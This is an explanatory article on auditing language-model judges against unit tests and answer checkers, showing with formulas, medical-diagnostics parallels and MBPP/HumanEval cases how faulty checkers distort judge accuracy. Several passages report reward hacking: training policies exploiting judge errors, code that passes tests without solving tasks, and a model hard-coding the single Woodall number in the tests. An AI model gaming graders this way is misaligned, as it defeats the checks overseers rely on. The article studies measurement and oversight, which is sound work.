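# Faulty unit tests and answer checkers as the standard for auditing language-model judges

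## What it means to audit a language-model judge against a program

A language-model judge is a language model that grades the output of another model. Developers use judges to rank models, to pick the best of several answers and to supply rewards during training. Judges make mistakes, so developers audit them, often by adding tasks that a computer program can also grade and counting how often the judge and the program disagree. Such an audit treats the program's verdicts as correct, but programs make mistakes too. When the program is wrong, the audit either counts a correct verdict by the judge as an error or misses an error that the judge also made.

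### How a judge's errors reach the model in training

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each response a reward, and a training step makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. The model in training is the policy. Under a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the training step weights response $i$ by its advantage:

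$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the grader accepts the response and 0 if it does not, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula has no term for whether the response is correct. If the grader rejects seven responses in a group of eight and accepts one that is wrong, the wrong response gets the only positive advantage, and the policy becomes more likely to write it again. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

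A program can supply the reward for some tasks but not for many others. In the training run reported in *Thomson* (2026), an exact-match program graded a set of reasoning puzzles, and a judge graded how well responses kept to a written constitution. The run also used judges for open-ended qualities of drafting and transactional work, because no program could fully specify what counts as correct there.

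A policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. *PROBE* (2026) trained a model to provoke AI agents into breaking rules, with a judge supplying part of the reward. One rule required an agent to get confirmation before changing anything. During training, the number of violations of this rule that the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed check written in code confirmed none of them. On 207 cases labeled by humans, the judge's agreement with the labels was near chance.

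### The audit, step by step

The comparison in *PROBE* between a judge and a fixed check is a small audit. In its general form the procedure runs as follows.

1. The auditor collects audit items, which are tasks like those the judge normally grades, except that a program can grade them as well. In a training run the auditor mixes them in with the other tasks.
2. The policy answers the audit items.
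3. The judge and the program, here called the checker, each grade the same outputs.
4. The auditor sorts the outputs by the two verdicts and reads every disagreement as an error of the judge.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | Agreement | Counted as a wrong acceptance by the judge |
| Judge rejects | Counted as a wrong rejection by the judge | Agreement |

The share of outputs in the two disagreement cells is the judge's apparent error rate. The auditor then assumes that the judge errs about as often on tasks that have no checker.

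Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, applied the design throughout training. The judge's verdict was the only reward, while a checker hidden from the policy graded the same answers. Growing disagreement between the two during training suggests that the policy is learning to pass the judge without solving the tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, recommends an outside measure like this because the test is circular if the same judge supplies the reward and measures the result. It lists a program, a different judge and a set of human labels as options.

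Human labels are expensive, and people disagree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement between annotators of 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, two widely used evaluations of chat models. A program that returns the same verdict every time looks attractive by comparison.

### The checker's own errors

A checker compares an output with a reference, which is either a test suite or an answer key.

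- A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test of a sorting function might pass in the list 3, 2, 1 and expect 1, 2, 3.
- An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the key, for example 1/2.
- A false accept is a wrong output that the grader accepts. A function that merely reverses its input passes the sorting test above, although it cannot sort.
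- A false reject is a correct output that the grader rejects. An answer checker that compares text, with 1/2 as its key, rejects 0.5.

Each kind of error has a rate, and the two rates have different denominators:

$$\text{false-accept rate} = P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{output wrong}), \qquad \text{false-reject rate} = P(\text{rejects} \mid \text{output correct})$$

If 20 of 100 outputs are wrong and the grader accepts two of those, its false-accept rate is 10%, not 2%. The definitions apply to both judges and checkers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses them for judges, and *AutoCode* (2025) uses them for test suites that a language model generated for programming contests.

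Both definitions depend on true correctness, which is whether the output does what the task asks, regardless of either grader's verdict. The two-by-two table leaves out this third variable, and adding it splits each cell in two.

| Judge | Checker | The audit's reading | If the output is truly correct | If the output is truly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Judge right | Both right | Both wrong |
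| Accepts | Rejects | Judge wrong | Judge right, checker wrong | Judge wrong, checker right |
| Rejects | Accepts | Judge wrong | Judge wrong, checker right | Judge right, checker wrong |
| Rejects | Rejects | Judge right | Both wrong | Both right |

The audit scores the judge correctly in four of these eight cases. In two others, the judge is right but the audit counts it as wrong. In the remaining two, the judge and the checker make the same mistake about the same output, so the audit counts the judge as right. More audit items of the same kind will not expose these shared errors. How much each case shifts the judge's measured accuracy depends on the rates, and the next section gives the formulas.

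Auditors can't observe true correctness directly, so the nearest substitute is adjudication, a careful decision by a person or procedure independent of both graders. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth and assume that annotators have settled their disagreements. The auditor also has to decide what "correct" covers. Gupta and Joshi point out that if a correct response must contain valid reasoning, then a response whose final answer matches the key but whose steps are flawed is a false accept.

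In *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of tasks in which AI agents operate computer software, human annotators, a language-model judge and a hard-coded checker graded the same 120 attempts. The checker matched the human verdict on 113 attempts, and the judge matched it on 95. The checker could inspect the state of the application directly, whereas the judge worked from screenshots and a record of the agent's actions. The checker was the better grader here, but it was still wrong on seven attempts by the human standard. With pass-or-fail verdicts, an audit that trusted the checker would have counted between 18 and 32 judge errors, depending on how many of those seven errors the judge shared, compared with 25 under the human labels. Checkers for such tasks are not always this accurate. In *SCALECUA* (2026), executable checks agreed with expert labels on 82.5% of 160 examples.

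### Why auditors trusted programs

Trust in programmatic checkers came from training practice. According to Gupta and Joshi, the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" entered the field with Tülu 3, a published recipe for the later stages of training a language model. The term meant replacing a learned reward model with a program that matches a final answer or runs tests. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, popularized the approach. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), its developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because policies exploited them and because they were costly. Gupta and Joshi write that researchers in this early period widely assumed programmatic rewards were hard to game. They quote a description of one method that calls exact match "unhackable" and cite an earlier survey's argument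 that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

The argument has some force because a string comparison gives the same verdict on the same input, however confident the answer sounds. Lyu and colleagues note that judges, by contrast, can accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. But a reference can be consistent and unaffected by tone and still be incomplete. The one-list sorting test has both properties, and the reversing function still passes it.

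Recent papers still use the language of exactness. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, from November 2026, calls the answer checker "exact". *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, counts their errors against an "oracle" built on SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark for spotting invented code, is more careful about one source of error. Its first labels came from a language model, and it warns that a wrong label penalises a judge that is right. It therefore adds code execution and expert review, which it expects to eliminate these errors.

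### How judge benchmarks get their labels

Published benchmarks for judges are audits of the same kind, with the labels fixed in advance. In *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), the judge sees two responses to a question and must pick the correct one. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times, graded the answers with a program, and kept only the questions that had both a passing and a failing answer. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The knowledge labels come from the answer key of MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions, and the coding labels from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with tests.

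While building the set, Tan and colleagues found that their program rejected some correct answers. They had asked for the chosen letter five times in a row so that the program could find it. On a question about jaw muscles, GPT-4o chose the right option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", and the program found no answer. They therefore had GPT-4o-mini grade the responses too, and dropped those on which it disagreed with the program. The two agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's answers to the MMLU-Pro questions. This filter catches formatting problems but is unlikely to catch a wrong answer key, because GPT-4o-mini received the key along with the response.

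*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 5,352 pairs, and covers code generation, code repair and test writing. For the first two tasks, a program is good if it passes every LiveCodeBench test and bad if it fails any. For the third, a proposed test is good if its expected output equals the one in the original dataset. The rule for programs can produce false accepts. If a "good" program passes only because the tests missed its bug, both programs in the pair are wrong and the judge has no right answer to choose.

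In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) later reported likely label errors in JudgeBench. They collected the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, estimated each model's overall ability, and flagged the items on which stronger models were more likely to contradict the label. In JudgeBench they flagged 14 of 97 knowledge items, 3 of 66 reasoning items, 3 of 41 mathematics items and 1 of 37 coding items. A flagged label may still be correct, since strong models sometimes converge on the same wrong answer. Across all seven benchmarks, a language model that reviewed the arguments on both sides found 81% of flagged items mislabelled or open to dispute, compared with 3% of the rest. The low count for coding is weak evidence that the tests there are sound, because the subset is small and stronger models have no correct program to converge on when both programs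 in a pair are wrong.

Land and Bikel also describe a mathematics pair in which both responses reach the right option but fail to repeat the letter five times. One response is labeled "correct" and the other "incorrect", so a judge that calls the pair a tie in both presentation orders scores zero on it.

These errors matter more as judges improve. In 2024 GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 51% on JudgeBench, about the same as guessing, and a few mislabelled pairs made little difference. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists scores as high as 93.5%, and at that level wrong labels could account for much of the remaining error. The benchmark is still in use. *VERA* (2026) used it in October to measure "objective-correctness".

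Studies that re-examined the disputed programs found that the judge had sometimes been right. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that a few of the judges' apparent wrong rejections were of faulty code that had passed the tests. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found many more such cases. Six models reviewed short Python and Java programs whose labels Farrag had already checked against the strongest public tests. When asked only for a verdict, the models rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct.

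Farrag then examined the 135 programs labeled correct that at least one model had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix along with its verdict. Earlier checks had found defects in 38 of them, and the new search found defects in 39 more. In 29 of those 39 cases, at least one model that rejected the program had identified the defect. With the corrected labels, the false-reject rate for verdicts alone fell to 3.7%, or to 5.0% if programs that fail only at numeric limits still count as correct. The corrected rates probably make the judges look somewhat better than they are, because the search concentrated on programs they had rejected. It was less likely to find defects that every model missed, which would count as errors by the judges.

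## How errors in the checker change a judge's measured accuracy

An audit sorts outputs by the checker's verdict because the auditor doesn't know which are truly correct. A faulty checker rejects some correct outputs and accepts some wrong ones, so a judge that grades those outputs correctly is marked wrong. The size of the distortion depends on the checker's error rates and on how often the policy's outputs are correct.

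### The two formulas

The calculation needs five quantities:

- $p$ is the share of the policy's outputs that are truly correct.
- $a$ and $r$ are the checker's false-accept and false-reject rates.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the judge's true false-accept and false-reject rates.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 outputs and half are correct. The checker accepts wrong outputs at a rate of $a = 0.05$ and rejects correct ones at a rate of $r = 0.10$, so it rejects 475 of the 500 wrong outputs and 50 of the 500 correct ones. A perfect judge accepts those 50 correct outputs. The auditor counts them as errors among the 525 outputs that the checker rejected and reports a false-accept rate of 9.5%, although the judge's true rate is zero.

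For a judge that also makes mistakes, the auditor's figure mixes two groups. Correct outputs that the checker rejected make up $pr$ of all outputs, and the judge accepts a share $1-\beta$ of them. Wrong outputs that the checker rejected make up $(1-p)(1-a)$ of all outputs, and the judge accepts a share $\alpha$ of those. The apparent false-accept rate is therefore

$$\alpha_{\text{app}} = \frac{p\,r\,(1-\beta) + (1-p)(1-a)\,\alpha}{p\,r + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

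The same reasoning, applied to the outputs that the checker accepted, gives the apparent false-reject rate:

$$\beta_{\text{app}} = \frac{p\,(1-r)\,\beta + (1-p)\,a\,(1-\alpha)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)\,a}$$

Both formulas assume that the judge and the checker err independently, given whether the output is correct. Among correct outputs, the judge must be equally likely to err whether the checker is right or wrong, and the same must hold among wrong outputs.

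A rearrangement shows what drives the distortion:

$$\alpha_{\text{app}} = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,P(\text{output correct} \mid \text{checker rejects})$$

$$\beta_{\text{app}} = \beta + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,P(\text{output wrong} \mid \text{checker accepts})$$

The factor $1-\alpha-\beta$ is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For any judge better than guessing, both added terms are zero or positive, so independent checker errors can make the judge look worse but never better. These errors add the most to the measured error rates of the best judges.

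### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem decades before language models existed. They often evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, also fallible test, which they call an imperfect reference standard. In their terms, $p$ is the prevalence of the disease, $1-\beta$ is the new test's sensitivity and $1-\alpha$ is its specificity. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives formulas equivalent to the ones above.

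Research on errors in the reference test goes back at least to Buck and Gart (1966), whose *Comparison of a screening test and a reference test in epidemiologic studies* dealt with indices of agreement and their relation to prevalence. A companion paper of the same year set out a probability model. Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) summarises the finding that researchers who ignore the standard test's false positives overestimate the new test's false negatives, and those who ignore the standard test's false negatives overestimate the new test's false positives. In one of their examples, which resembles a judge audit, researchers inflated a computer's measured error rates by treating a physician's diagnoses as correct.

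The effect can be large in real data. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a study of a cell test for precancerous lesions that used biopsy as the reference. Earlier research had estimated the biopsy's sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%. The cell test's estimated sensitivity was 65% when measured against the biopsy, and 89% after a correction that assumed the two tests err independently. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* studied 623 patient samples, with a bacterial culture that missed some infections as the reference. Treating the culture as the truth understated both the sensitivity and the specificity of every new test.

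### Why a stable judge seems to drift

Sensitivity and specificity are useful because, in principle, they do not depend on how common a disease is. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) pointed out that the measured values do depend on it when the reference is imperfect. In a judge audit, the measured error rates therefore change as the policy improves and the share of correct answers rises.

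The table uses the same checker as the earlier example, with $a = 0.05$ and $r = 0.10$, and varies only the policy. It compares a perfect judge with one that accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones. All the figures are illustrations computed from the formulas, not measurements.

| Share of outputs truly correct | Perfect judge, apparent false-accept rate | Perfect judge, apparent false-reject rate | 10% judge, apparent false-accept rate | 10% judge, apparent false-reject rate |
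|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 18.2% | 12.1% | 24.5% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| 0.9 | 48.6% | 0.6% | 48.9% | 10.5% |

The perfect judge's apparent false-accept rate rises from 2.6% to 48.6% as the policy improves, even though the judge does not change. When 200 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the checker rejects 20 correct outputs and 760 wrong ones. When 900 are correct, it rejects 90 correct outputs and 95 wrong ones, so nearly half of its rejections are mistakes. The audit counts each of these mistakes as a false accept by the judge. The apparent false-reject rate falls because there are fewer wrong outputs for the checker to accept.

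An auditor who saw these figures during a training run would probably conclude that the judge was growing lenient or that the policy had learned to fool it. Lyu and colleagues treat growing disagreement between judge and checker as a sign of such exploitation. In this illustration, total disagreement also grows, from 6% of outputs to 9.5%, even though the judge is still perfect. The total moves much less than the false-accept rate because, with a perfect judge, it always lies between $a$ and $r$.

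At $p = 0.9$ the audit can also barely distinguish the two judges by their leniency. One accepts no wrong outputs and the other accepts 10% of them, yet their apparent false-accept rates are 48.6% and 48.9%. With a more accurate checker, the same problem appears at a higher $p$. Lowering $r$ from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the perfect judge's apparent false-accept rate at $p = 0.9$ to 8.7%, but the rate still reaches 51% when the policy is right 99% of the time.

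In simulations, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that uncorrected sensitivity approached its true value as prevalence approached one, and uncorrected specificity did so as prevalence approached zero. An audit of a weak policy, which produces few correct outputs, therefore gives a fairly good estimate of how often the judge accepts wrong outputs. An audit of a strong policy gives a fairly good estimate of how often the judge rejects correct ones.

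The argument does not depend on training, so the same shift appears when an auditor compares two policies, or easy items with hard ones. A judge that treats all models alike will seem more lenient toward the stronger model. If that model comes from the same developer as the judge, an auditor could mistake the difference for favouritism.

In question answering, a checker's "incorrect" labels can be wrong far more often than its "correct" labels. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined a public collection of answers labelled by whether they agreed with a list of references. Annotators looked up the facts without seeing the references. After weighting, an estimated 30% or so of the sampled answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were factually wrong. A judge that graded the facts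 perfectly would therefore show a false-accept rate of about 30% and a false-reject rate of about 4% on this sample.

Conversely, an improvement in the policy can hide a real change in the judge. Suppose the judge is perfect when the policy is right 20% of the time, but rejects 10% of correct outputs once the policy is right 90% of the time. With the same illustrative checker, the judge's apparent false-reject rate falls from 18.2% to 10.6%, even though its true rate has risen from 0% to 10%.

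Statistics that need no reference labels can also mislead, because they can mainly reflect the outputs a judge graded. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this for KR-20, which measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank a set of responses. Evaluators have begun to use such statistics to assess judges. Zhu built 210 short answers by randomly choosing which points of a ten-item checklist each would contain, so the correct verdict on every point was known. On the 180 answers that received usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

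### When the judge and the checker make the same mistakes

So far we have assumed that the judge and the checker err independently. If they tend to err on the same outputs, the audit can overstate the judge's accuracy.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, two graders disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. This gives an identity that holds with or without independence:

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - e_J - e_C + 2\,e_{\text{both}}$$

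Here $e_J$ is the share of all outputs that the judge grades wrongly, $e_C$ is the same share for the checker, and $e_{\text{both}}$ is the share that both grade wrongly. Compared with grading an output correctly, a judge's error lowers agreement if the checker grades that output correctly and raises it by the same amount if the checker also gets it wrong.

The next table applies the identity to three judges, again with $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.05$ and $r = 0.10$ as illustrative values.

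| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 92.5% |
| Same error rates as the checker, independent errors | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| Copies every verdict of the checker | 92.5% | 100% |

The audit ranks the copying judge above the perfect one and scores the two imperfect judges almost 14 points apart, although those two are equally accurate.

A judge scores higher than a perfect judge whenever the checker also makes more than half of the judge's errors. Suppose a judge repeats all of the checker's mistakes, which affect 7.5% of outputs, and makes mistakes of its own on another 6.5%. It is wrong on 14% of outputs but agrees with the checker on 93.5%, compared with 92.5% for a perfect judge.

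Subtil and colleagues express the same effect as an extra term in the formulas. Let $c_1$ be the covariance between the two graders' verdicts among truly correct outputs, and $c_0$ the covariance among truly wrong ones. A positive covariance means that the graders tend to accept and reject the same outputs. Translated into judge and checker, their result is

$$\alpha_{\text{app}}^{\text{dep}} = \alpha_{\text{app}} - \frac{p\,c_1 + (1-p)\,c_0}{P(\text{checker rejects})}$$

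The apparent false-reject rate has the same correction, with $P(\text{checker accepts})$ as the denominator. For a judge with the same error rates as the checker at $p = 0.5$, the formula for independent errors gives an apparent false-accept rate of 13.1%. If the judge copies the checker's verdicts, the covariance term subtracts the same 13.1 percentage points, so the apparent rate is zero.

Even partly correlated errors can distort a test's measured accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which prevalence is 20% and the reference test misses half of all cases but raises no false alarms. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. Its measured sensitivity is also 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but rises to 96% if the tests have a correlation of 0.4 among people who have the disease.

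The covariance can also be negative. Subtil and colleagues note that this may happen when two tests detect different subgroups of patients. Similarly, a judge might be good at noticing that a program misreads its instructions, while the unit tests are good at catching crashes on unusual inputs. Each grader then tends to be right where the other is wrong, and the judge's measured accuracy is even lower than the formulas for independent errors predict.

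Feng, Zhang and Chen observed a reversed ranking in a related problem. They compared rules for converting a model's stated confidence into a probability that its answer is correct, and scored the rules by the mean squared difference between that probability and the label. Their labels came from exact matching against a reference list, which rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The rules selected using these labels beat the model's raw confidence by 0.239 when scored on the same labels, but were worse than it by 0.103 when scored on human labels for the same 141 answers.

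The selected rules had scored higher by giving low confidence to correct answers that the matching rejected, much as a judge's measured accuracy rises when it repeats a checker's false rejects. On a fresh set of questions, the rules were again worse under human labels, but only by 0.017, and the confidence interval included zero. The size of the reversal depends on the data.

### Where shared errors come from

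Hui and Walter considered it reasonable to assume that two tests err independently if they have "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. A checker that runs a program and a judge that reads its code may still make related errors, although their methods look similarly unrelated, because the judge often receives information from the checker and some outputs are hard for both to assess.

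**The judge sees the test results.** Farrag describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026) in which models reviewed code changes written by an AI agent. When the reviewers received the official test results instead of unchecked evidence, five of six rejected fewer acceptable changes, and two judged every change correctly. If the same tests also supply the labels in an audit, a reviewer could get a perfect score just by repeating the results, even if it reviews code poorly. The form of the evidence may matter. Farrag also cites work by Zhan and colleagues (2026) in which merely telling two judges that all tests had passed had no significant effect.

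A judge given the same faulty references that are used to audit it can repeat their errors. Feng, Zhang and Chen collected 26 answers that the reference labels marked incorrect but that their annotators found factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.29 and 0.34 on average, on a scale where 1 means correct. Judges given retrieved facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78. Gaps in the references had lowered the judges' scores, and an audit against those references would have counted the lower scores as more accurate.

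How often a judge follows a wrong answer key depends on the model and on the error. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. GPT-5 followed the wrong key in 95% to 99.7% of cases across four sets of questions. GPT-4o often overrode the key when the replacement was a random name or term, and on one set of science questions it followed the key only half the time. When the replacement was a plausible wrong answer, it followed the key in 77% to 90% of cases. When the wrong key matched a judge's own wrong answer, the judge followed it about as reliably as a correct key.

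Lee, Hwang and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge overrides the answer key, because their judges had instructions to grade by it. An audit of true correctness would reach the opposite conclusion, because the judge that follows the key most closely also shares the most errors with it. Mistakes in real answer keys are also more likely to be plausible than random, and judges tend to accept plausible mistakes.

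Feng, Wang and colleagues note that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the annotators' biases and inconsistencies. The same should hold for a judge trained on a test suite's verdicts. If the suite never checks empty inputs, the judge learns from the suite's verdicts to accept code that mishandles them.

**Some errors are hard for any grader to detect.** Subtil and colleagues give the example of tests that detect severe disease more easily than mild disease, and so miss the same mild cases. In code, the equivalent is a bug that appears only on a rare input. A short test suite may omit that input and a judge may overlook it, even though neither grader has any information from the other.

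Dependence between the judge's errors and the checker's does not always seriously distort the judge's measured accuracy. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) examined statistical models that estimate test accuracy without a perfect reference. Ignoring dependence generally caused little bias, even when a shared factor moderately affected both tests. The greatest possible covariance came from a yes-or-no factor that affected both very strongly. A judge that sees a pass-or-fail test result is close to that extreme, so it deserves more concern than a judge that merely has difficulty with the same programs as the checker.

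### How shared errors hide real drift

Shared errors are most dangerous when they become more common during training, because the judge then appears to improve in the audit. Suppose the same illustrative checker grades 1,000 outputs, half of them correct. It accepts 25 wrong outputs and rejects 50 correct ones. At first the judge is perfect, so it disagrees with the checker on those 75 outputs and their agreement is 92.5%.

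Now suppose that the policy learns to write code that passes the tests without solving the task, until the checker accepts 200 of the 500 wrong outputs. Suppose also that the judge, which can see the test results, has come to rely on them entirely, so it accepts the same 200 wrong outputs and rejects the same 50 correct ones. Its agreement with the checker rises from 92.5% to 100%, while its true accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The audit records no false accepts, although the judge's true false-accept rate has risen from zero to 40%.

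This example changes the checker's error rate as well as the judge's. The earlier calculations simplified by holding $a$ and $r$ fixed, but training a policy changes the kinds of outputs that the checker and judge grade.

### Corrections that take their labels as true

A growing body of work corrects evaluation scores for the errors of language-model judges. It uses the same algebra as the medical literature but usually assumes that a set of true labels is available. Lee and colleagues, for instance, adapt an adjustment from Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, who showed that the frequency of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of a policy's outputs, the corrected estimate of the share that is truly correct is

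$$\hat{p} = \frac{s - \hat{\alpha}}{1 - \hat{\alpha} - \hat{\beta}}$$

The estimates $\hat{\alpha}$ and $\hat{\beta}$ come from a calibration set in which every output has a judge's verdict and a human label that counts as the truth.

If those labels contain errors, the correction can make a correct score wrong. Suppose an auditor calibrates a perfect judge against the illustrative checker at $p = 0.5$ and gets the apparent rates of 9.5% and 5.3%. The judge then grades a new policy that is right 90% of the time and gives it a correct score of 90%, which the formula changes to 94.4%. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, the formula changes a correct score of 20% to 12.3%. The gap between the two policies grows from 70 points to 82.

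Lee and colleagues show that their estimator stays unbiased when the calibration and test sets contain different shares of correct outputs. The proof assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Faulty labels make the measured error rates change with the share of correct outputs (see the first table), so the guarantee no longer applies.

Comparisons between models are even easier to get wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one calibration set for two models can reverse their order if the judge's error rates differ between them. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring Youden's index separately for each model. On biology questions, one judge's index was 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. Fiedler attributes such a gap to how the judge handles the two models, but faulty labels can also create one. In the first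 table, they give the perfect judge an apparent index of 0.79 for the weakest policy and 0.51 for the strongest.

Other methods also assume that the labels are correct. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) limits the probability of certifying a model as safe when its failure rate is too high, and it treats the human label as the true one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gets its calibration labels from what it calls an oracle, such as a human expert. Both methods account for the uncertainty from having few labels. Enlarging the calibration set reduces that uncertainty but not the bias from wrong labels.

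*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns in an appendix that if an auditor treats imperfect human labels as the truth, the estimated rates describe the judge's agreement with the annotator, not its correctness. It gives a correction for annotators whose error rates are known, but the correction assumes that the judge and annotator err independently given the truth. In medical research, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues used simulations to test two established corrections when errors were dependent. Neither recovered the true accuracy of the new medical test unless the dependence was close to zero.

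## MBPP: three tests per task, and a larger suite that also errs

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python tasks. Each task has a written description, a reference solution and a few unit tests. Researchers use the collections to compare and train coding models and to test judges of code. The original tests accept many wrong programs. Researchers later built larger suites that catch most of these, but at least one, MBPP+, also rejects correct programs.

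Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured the first problem on HumanEval. They wrote EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra tests, and used it to raise the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. The pass rates of 26 language models fell on the enlarged suite, HumanEval+. The largest drop ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts per task counted. GPT-4 solved 88.4% of the tasks on HumanEval and 76.2% on HumanEval+.

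Some rankings also changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on HumanEval+. The choice of inputs mattered more than their number, since a selection of about 16 tests per task lowered the scores almost as much as the full suite.

### A wrong program that passes three tests

MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, has even fewer tests per task. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, asked crowdworkers to write 974 tasks, each with a description, a working function and three test cases. Task 11 asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. A program that deletes every occurrence would be wrong whenever the character appears more than twice.

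| String and character | Correct result | Result of deleting every occurrence | In the original tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hello", "l" | "heo" | "heo" | Yes |
| "abcda", "a" | "bcd" | "bcd" | Yes |
| "PHP", "P" | "H" | "H" | Yes |
| "hellolloll", "l" | "helollol" | "heoo" | No |

The program passes all three tests because no test string contains the character more than twice. Austin and colleagues inspected their best model's solutions to this task and found that all of them had the same flaw and had passed. An audit based on these tests would penalise a judge that noticed the flaw.

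Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 tasks to estimate how common such cases were. Their model had solved 33 of the tasks under the original tests but only 29 under both sets, so about 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong, though 50 tasks give only a rough estimate. The researchers also found a rarer kind of false accept. When asked to recognise Woodall numbers, an integer sequence, the model wrote a function that returned true only for 383, the one Woodall number in the tests.

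### Where a larger suite gets its answers

EvalPlus builds its tests in four steps.

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and proposes about 30 inputs for each task.
2. A program alters these inputs, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and so produces about a thousand more.
3. A filter removes inputs that break the task's contract, meaning the conditions that a valid input must meet, such as "n is a positive integer".
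4. The tool runs the reference solution on each remaining input and stores its output as the expected answer.

The fourth step makes the whole suite depend on one program. If the reference solution has a bug, the suite's expected outputs are wrong too, so it rejects correct code and accepts any program with the same bug.

Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One solution, which should check whether a date is valid, rejects 31 December 1999 because a condition is missing brackets, and none of the original tests exposed the mistake. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them for HumanEval+.

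The EvalPlus project later extended 378 of the MBPP tasks in the same way. The resulting suite, MBPP+, adds an average of 105.4 tests per task to the original 3.1. A 2026 experiment showed that some of its reference solutions still contained bugs.

### Training the same model with either suite

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 MBPP tasks. In one set of runs, a program earned a reward by passing the original tests. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+. Everything else was the same, including the GRPO training method. Each set had five runs of 400 steps with different random seeds.

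Zhang used the extra tests instead of the original ones. On 313 of the 378 tasks, the two sets share no inputs, so a program can fail the original tests and pass the extra ones. This happened for 1.25% of the programs rewarded for passing the extra tests, across the main runs of this model and two others.

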